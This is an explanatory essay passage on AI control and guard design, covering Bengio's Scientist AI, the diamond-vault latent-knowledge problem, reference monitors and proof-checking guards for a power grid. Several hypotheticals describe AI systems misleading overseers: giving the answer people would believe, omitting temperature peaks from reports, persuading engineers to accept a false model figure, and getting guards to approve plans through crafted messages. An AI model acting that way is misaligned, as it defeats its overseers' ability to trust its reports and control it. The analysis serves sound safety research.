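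The owners of a diamond in a vault could train an AI guard to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two ways of answering would fit those cases. The AI could report what its own model of the vault implies about the diamond, or it could report what a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth.

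More training cases can make this worse. Suppose the owners label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong because of a trick they never discovered. An AI that reports the truth agrees with 9,980 of their labels, while one that reports what people would believe agrees with all 10,000. Training that rewards agreement will select the second. The robot claw that only seemed to hold an object succeeded through the same weakness, because people judged it by what a camera showed.

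Bengio's labels let us ask the two questions separately. "A guard watching the camera wrote that the diamond is safe" is labelled as a claim, and "the diamond is safe" as a fact to infer. During training, the Predictor has to give a probability to each. A theft may explain other records, such as an open door or a diamond for sale, that a belief about the camera would not. If "diamond" has to mean the same thing in millions of statements about jewellery, light and theft, "the diamond is safe" is less likely to mean only that the picture looks right.

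The argument is weakest where few facts have been verified. In most areas of life, the data would contain almost nothing but claims, so the Predictor would have to learn what a factual statement means from measurements and proofs, then apply that meaning elsewhere. It might instead learn that a statement is true when well-informed people would accept it. This meaning works almost perfectly on every question that people can check, but it fails on questions such as whether a new AI's design contains a flaw too subtle for any expert to find. When asked after his 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hard, Bengio said that the meanings of inferred statements might drift in this way and that he could not completely rule it out.

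He does not claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and according to the 2026 paper, a network might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words.

### Whether a guard needs a full solution

The objection would be close to right if a trustworthy guard required a complete solution to this problem. A complete solution would have to get true answers from an AI about things no person could check, and this inability to check is a large part of what makes alignment hard.

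An AI that answered every question truthfully would still not quite solve alignment. It would give its makers most of the knowledge they need, but it might truthfully report that it was about to do something terrible. Its makers would then have to stop it, and they would still not know how to build one that behaved better. They would also have to ask the right questions. According to the 2026 paper, defining harm well enough to withstand a system that searches for loopholes would arguably solve alignment by itself. Bengio hopes to avoid needing a perfect definition by having the Predictor consider several readings of an ordinary-language description and become less confident when those readings disagree.

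In the 2025 talk, Bengio argues that a guard needs only one-sided honesty. It may fail to reveal what it knows, as long as it never confidently states a falsehood. The program allows an action if the guard confidently reports that the risk is below the threshold, and blocks it if the guard reports that it does not know. A guard that fails to reveal what it knows is therefore less useful but no more dangerous, at least where blocking is safe.

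The argument for this kind of honesty starts with statements whose truth someone could in principle work out, such as theorems. A network trained on enough of them should learn to judge new ones correctly or answer "unknown". The argument does not apply directly to future harm, which is uncertain, but the statement "given the data, the probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false, even if working it out takes an enormous calculation. Bengio would have the Predictor answer questions of that kind.

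This requires less than a full solution, and it suits a guard's task. Three different Predictors might run the vault's alarm. The first allows for the possibility that a thief faked the picture and gives a 75% probability that the diamond is there. The second computes that the diamond is gone but answers "unknown". Both answers lead the program to treat the vault as unsafe, which is what the owners want. The third has learned to interpret "the diamond is there" as "people would believe the diamond is there", so it gives a probability of 99% and the alarm doesn't sound.

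The definition of one-sided honesty rules out the third Predictor, but training still has to produce a Predictor that meets the definition, and the mathematics assumes that the Predictor has learned what the words mean. Bengio's proposal therefore removes the need for a guard to reveal everything it knows, but the central difficulty of the vault remains for every question whose answer people cannot check. There may be few such questions when a guard approves changes to a server, but they may include most of the important ones when it approves the designs of more capable AI systems.

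The guarantee applies only as data and computing power grow without limit, so any real guard will still make some confident errors. These may be rare on ordinary questions, but the system being watched could search for them. A guard that often answers "unknown" would also tire its operators, as frequent false alarms do.

### What exists so far

Most of Scientist AI is still a plan. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for labelling facts and claims but gives no finished labelling method. Its case for safety consists of definitions, proofs and informal arguments. The simulated game in the 2024 paper tested the rule for choosing a cautious theory. The game used a short list of theories and had no language to interpret, so it gives no evidence about whether a network can learn to separate what is true from what people would say.

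LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article from Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' models. Building a full agent on the same principles would take about as much computing power as a leading model, which Bengio says his organisation could not afford without help from companies, governments or philanthropists.

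Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first version would be "scrappy" and that the mathematics probably would not apply to it, because it would not meet all the conditions. He still expects it to reduce the risk somewhat if companies add it to their existing monitors. To save money, LawZero may begin by using small models or by further training an existing language model. An existing model has already learned from unlabelled text, so it may start with the imitated motives that the labels are supposed to prevent. The 2026 paper rules out using one for the real Predictor for this reason.

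Such a model could nevertheless provide the first real test of the idea. LawZero could take two copies of one language model and train one further on labelled data and the other on the same text without labels. It could then ask both about cases like the vault, in which people believe something that the researchers have arranged to be false. If the labelled copy gave the popular answer as often as the other copy, the labels would not be working as intended. If it gave that answer less often, the result would be encouraging, although the researchers could only test the model on deceptions that they understood themselves.

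## Guards that only check proofs

Bengio's guard estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, so its operators have to trust the judgement of a trained network. Another kind of guard checks proofs instead of estimating harm. It requires the watched system to submit a proof that its plan is safe, checks each step, and blocks the plan if any step fails. Finding the proof may take enormous ability, but the guard can be a short program that people wrote by hand. The author planning a tour checked the agent's route this way, by adding up the fares.

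In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark wants proofs that the laws of physics rule out a harm, rather than proofs that persuade a judge. If an AI can find such proofs for the plans that matter, the objection's fourth premise fails. The trusted part of the guard would not be a capable AI, so nobody would have to align it.

### An exact meaning for "incorruptible"

Computer security has had a precise description of an incorruptible guard since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might write programs to steal secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which checks a list of what each user may do whenever that user's program tries to use data, a device or another program. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this checking.

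| Requirement | What it prevents | Can a large neural network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs must go through it every time | Going around the guard | Yes, if the surrounding system leaves no other route |
| Nobody can tamper with it | Altering the guard | In part |
| It is small enough for people to analyse and test fully | Exploiting a mistake that nobody found | No |

Whether a watched system can bypass its guard depends on the computers that connect them, so a large network can meet this requirement as well as a small program can. Preventing a bypass is still hard, as OpenAI found when its supposedly isolated agents opened a channel to one another.

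Tampering is a harder case. Operators can prevent anyone from changing a network's numbers, but a cleverly written message may still make the network approve something it would normally block, which gives an attacker much the same result as altering it.

Size is the main obstacle. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of the time, which had about 100,000 instructions. A leading AI model has many billions of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them do. Researchers can prove narrow facts about some networks, such as that small changes to an input won't change the output. To prove that a network blocks every dangerous plan, they would first need an exact definition of a dangerous plan. If they had one, a program simpler than the network might be able to apply it.

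The remedy is to use the large network only where nobody has to trust it. It can search for proofs, and a small program that meets all three of Anderson's requirements can check them.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that work this way. Each design has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

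The paper ranks verifiers from 0, for no measurable guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough that people can read it. Automated tools that search for failures rank in the middle. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where the verifier can also quantify how much remains unchecked. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people only have to understand the checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines, rather than the proof or the AI that found it.

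### One controller, from specification to certificate

Managing the power supply from minute to minute was one application David Dalrymple considered in 2024, in the original thesis for the ARIA programme that Ammann now directs. As a much simplified example of how the parts fit together, suppose an AI sets a target every minute for the power flowing through a single line, which overheats above 100 megawatts.

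The specification is that the flow never exceeds 100 megawatts. The world model contains three facts about the equipment:

- It delivers the target to within 2 megawatts.
- The flow can then rise by at most 6 megawatts before the next command.
- A single command can cut the flow by at least 20 megawatts.

If the AI proposes a target of 92, the highest possible flow is 92 + 2 + 6 = 100, so a proof of safety exists and the guard lets the command through. If it proposes 95, the flow could reach 103, so no valid proof exists and a simple backup controller sets the target to 80 instead. The backup can always do this, because the flow was at most 100 and one command can cut it by 20. So if the line is safe in one minute, it is also safe in the next, and by the same argument in every later minute, whatever the AI proposes.

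Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes a backup of this kind. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the certificate is faulty or late, the backup takes over, relying on the certificate from the previous step. If the AI fails to find a proof in time, the grid therefore becomes less efficient but not less safe.

A real grid has thousands of lines, so nobody could write the proof by hand. An AI could search for a formula that gives every possible state of the grid a danger score. The checker would need proof that the grid starts with a score of zero or less, that every overloaded state scores above zero, and that no permitted step takes the score from zero or less to above zero. Together, these imply that the grid never becomes overloaded in the model. In the example with one line, the score is the flow minus 100.

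In the 2026 thesis, Ammann describes how an AI can learn such formulas, called neural certificates, for systems too complicated for an ordinary proof. An AI may need a long search to find one, but checking it takes far less computation.

The specification can also be about people instead of power lines. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example in symbols, which in words is

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not if it did nothing) < 0.0001.

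The formula compares the AI's actions with doing nothing, so operators don't blame the AI for a lightning strike. But this comparison also excuses an AI that lets a blackout happen when it could have prevented it, because the same people would have been harmed if it had done nothing. A reader could easily miss this flaw, even though the formula is only one line long. A company that bought the controller to prevent blackouts would need to add another requirement.

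### A harm the specification never mentioned

Suppose the controller also writes a weekly report for the grid's staff. An old transformer has been overheating in the afternoons. The report gives its average temperature, which is normal, and omits the peaks. The staff postpone an inspection, and two months later the transformer fails and cuts power to a hospital.

Every command the controller gave met the specification, and every proof was correct. The specification limits the flow through the lines but does not cover reports, so the guard did not check them. The controller need not have intended harm. If its training rewarded it for keeping equipment in service, it could have learned that alarming reports lead to shutdowns for maintenance.

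The company could add a rule that every figure in a report must match an instrument reading, but this report would pass because the average was accurate. A rule that reports must include peak temperatures would catch this omission but not the omission of other data. To forbid misleading reports in general, the specification would need a model of what the staff will believe after reading them, which is far harder to write than a limit on a power line.

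It would be better to have a short program write the reports instead of the AI. The program could print the instrument readings in a fixed format, and the AI's only output would be a target for each power line. This works for a power grid because the company wants numbers from the AI, but it wouldn't work for an AI whose job is to give advice.

### The people behind the proof

Nobody can flatter, frighten or tire out a proof checker, but people write and approve the specification and the world model, so anyone who wants to get a dangerous plan through has a reason to manipulate them instead. Suppose an AI assistant persuades the engineers that the flow can rise by only 4 megawatts between commands. The guard will then accept targets of up to 94 megawatts, and the real flow could reach 102 even though every proof is valid. Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates"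 in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis anticipates part of this problem. In its plan, AI models of roughly human ability help draft the specification and the world model, people review every change, and only the proving systems are allowed to be much more capable than humans. This keeps the most persuasive AI away from the reviewers. However, the drafting models and the provers all start as copies of the same general model, so the drafting models may share any unwanted goals it has.

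People reviewing a specification are still in a much better position than an operator with ten minutes to decide whether to overrule a guard. They can take months, consult outsiders and try the specification on simulated cases. Dalrymple and colleagues add that regulators and the public could challenge it too. Reviewers also have much less to read because, as Dalrymple argues in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), requirements are generally far simpler than the plans that meet them. In the grid example, the engineers have to check four numbers, while the controller issues 525,600 commands a year.

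This is a good reply to worries about persuasion and pressure, because a manipulator would have to fool many people, for a long time, about a fixed text. It is a weaker reply to worries about ignorance, because another month of review won't necessarily help if no engineer has realised that the line can carry less power in hot weather.

The reply also assumes that the text stays the same long enough for people to review it. Grids change constantly, and Dalrymple's thesis lists keeping network models up to date with new rooftop solar panels as its own task. If a team has to approve 20 changes to the world model in an eight-hour day, it has 24 minutes for each. Its members are then making live decisions and share most of the weaknesses of operators who review a guard's alarms.

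### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

ARIA backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original plan was to build tools for writing models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and show that a gatekeeper could manage something valuable, such as an electricity grid. Dalrymple also hoped to convince governments and companies to agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with measurable safety guarantees. Under the assumptions in his thesis, they might keep to that agreement if the dangerous period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

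In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its competition for a team to do the machine-learning work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this work without a dedicated team. He would probably have selected nobody anyway. The programme would instead extend its tools to software, hardware and other areas. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure.

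Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives the same reason for moving £18 million from machine learning to the tools. It also gives a political reason: countries have become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. Possible later applications include energy grids.

Neither reason is a technical failure of proof checking, and better AI should make proofs easier to find. But the change is not evidence that the full gatekeeper would have worked, because ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained controllers to be verifiable.

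A verified firewall is much closer to Anderson's reference monitor than to a guard that understands the consequences of an AI's actions. Every message has to pass through it, and it can be small enough to verify. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. However, a firewall may check a message's origin and form without checking whether following it would be wise.

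Ammann also leaves open how much of the work AI can do, because that "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". With a proof checker, people don't have to trust the AI that writes the proofs, but they still have to trust any AI that helps them decide what to prove.

### Whether harm can be a formula

Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 framework, told 80,000 Hours that stating harm as a formula is "essentially impossible" in matters that involve humans and society. He now prefers a guard that predicts harm from descriptions in ordinary language.

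The objection is convincing against a rule such as "never harm anyone", but not against a limit of 100 megawatts. Designers can often avoid defining harm by forbidding something easier to define. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These would be useful even without a general definition of harm.

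However, a capable system may find harms that the definition doesn't cover. A synthesiser that blocks every pathogen on a list may still make a new one. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it when a system optimises against the measure, so more capable systems need more accurate specifications.

Designers can compensate by forbidding much more than harm. In his 2023 list, Dalrymple proposes penalising any plan that moves the world far from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. A commenter asked how this would prevent an AI from driving people mad with propaganda, a catastrophe that seems impossible to define without deciding what people should believe. Dalrymple answered that the AI would submit only a proof about its plan, with no arguments about values, and that the penalty would steer it away from plans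 involving propaganda.

The commenter then pointed out that every useful plan changes the world, and asked how the penalty would distinguish useful changes from propaganda. Nobody in the discussion offered a definition that would. A power company can avoid the problem by letting its controller do very little besides set power levels, but a guard for the whole world would have to solve it. Dalrymple himself gave the whole approach about a 30% chance of working in time.

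### Whether the world model is good enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to show that bugs would not make the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

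Living things are even harder to model. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A critical reader replied that nobody has to simulate a body to prove that a synthesiser will refuse the sequences on a list. That is right, but somebody still has to decide which sequences belong on the list, and nobody can decide that by proof.

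Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. In the model of the power line, the only assumption about how people use electricity is that the flow can rise by at most 6 megawatts in a minute, and the proof covers every pattern of use within that limit. A more cautious model is more likely to be true but makes the controller less useful. If the limit were 30 megawatts, the controller could never set a target above 68.

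The paper also shows how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of *n* steps, the system meets its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Suppose the chance is one in a million each minute. Over a year, the guarantee falls to

0.999999^525,600 ≈ 59%.

A guarantee of 99.99% for the year would require the chance of error each minute to be about one in five billion. Engineers could not confirm this by watching the line, because they would expect only one error in 10,000 years. They would need good physical reasons to believe it. The true risk may be much lower than the bound suggests, since many errors in the model would do no harm.

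Operators can also compare the instrument readings with the model and switch to the backup when the two disagree. This helps if the warning comes early. But the proof that the backup is safe relies on the same model, so a sudden error could defeat both controllers.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, while the guard's model must be good enough to rule out every dangerous plan. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A company that relies on tests, for example, assumes that real use will resemble the tests.

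Imprecise models are therefore a poor reason to reject proofs, though they do mean that proofs shouldn't be presented as guarantees about the world. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly supports formal verification but complains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much for it.

Dickson already expected AI to help find proofs, so its recent success in mathematics does not answer his objection. He thinks the hard part is building the models and collecting the data. Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis without measuring anything, but a proof about a power line is reliable only if the figure of 6 megawatts is accurate.

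Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A power company can inspect its own equipment, although it might miss a defect or a backdoor, but a customer who uses an AI over the internet cannot inspect the machine.

### The tools that build the checker

Reading a few hundred lines of code is not enough to establish that a checker works, because a program called a compiler translates those lines into the machine instructions that the computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could insert a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. When it translates a new version of the compiler, it copies all of these malicious instructions into the result. Its author can then delete them from the compiler's readable code,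 and each new translated version will still contain them. A compiler like this could make a proof checker accept any proof that contains a secret phrase.

David A. Wheeler published a practical defence in 2005 that uses an unrelated second compiler. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's readable code into a new compiler, which then translates the same code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick, and each compiler always translates the same code in the same way, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden trick would make the files differ, unless the second compiler contained a matching trick. The second compiler may have other faults, so it does not need to be perfectly trustworthy.

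Operators can similarly commission several checkers from different teams, build them with different compilers and run them all on the same proof. This works better for checkers than for AI guards, because two checkers that apply the same rules must agree about a proof, so any disagreement reveals a fault. Two AI guards may disagree about a plan without either being faulty. The proof also stays the same, so someone can recheck it years later on a computer that the watched system has never touched.

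Dalrymple's list includes the related point that verifying the verifier does not start an endless regress, because people can verify the checker themselves using a program such as Lean. Lean also has to run on a computer, but operators can apply Wheeler's approach to it too.

The computer itself can also be a weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row. A proof that assumes memory is reliable leaves out this attack, just as the grid's specification left out the weekly report. The paper proposes building computers from simple components that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. A power company could also run the checker on a separate machine that accepts only a proof file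 from the watched system. That would leave the watched system very little to attack, but the company would still have to verify the code that opens the file.
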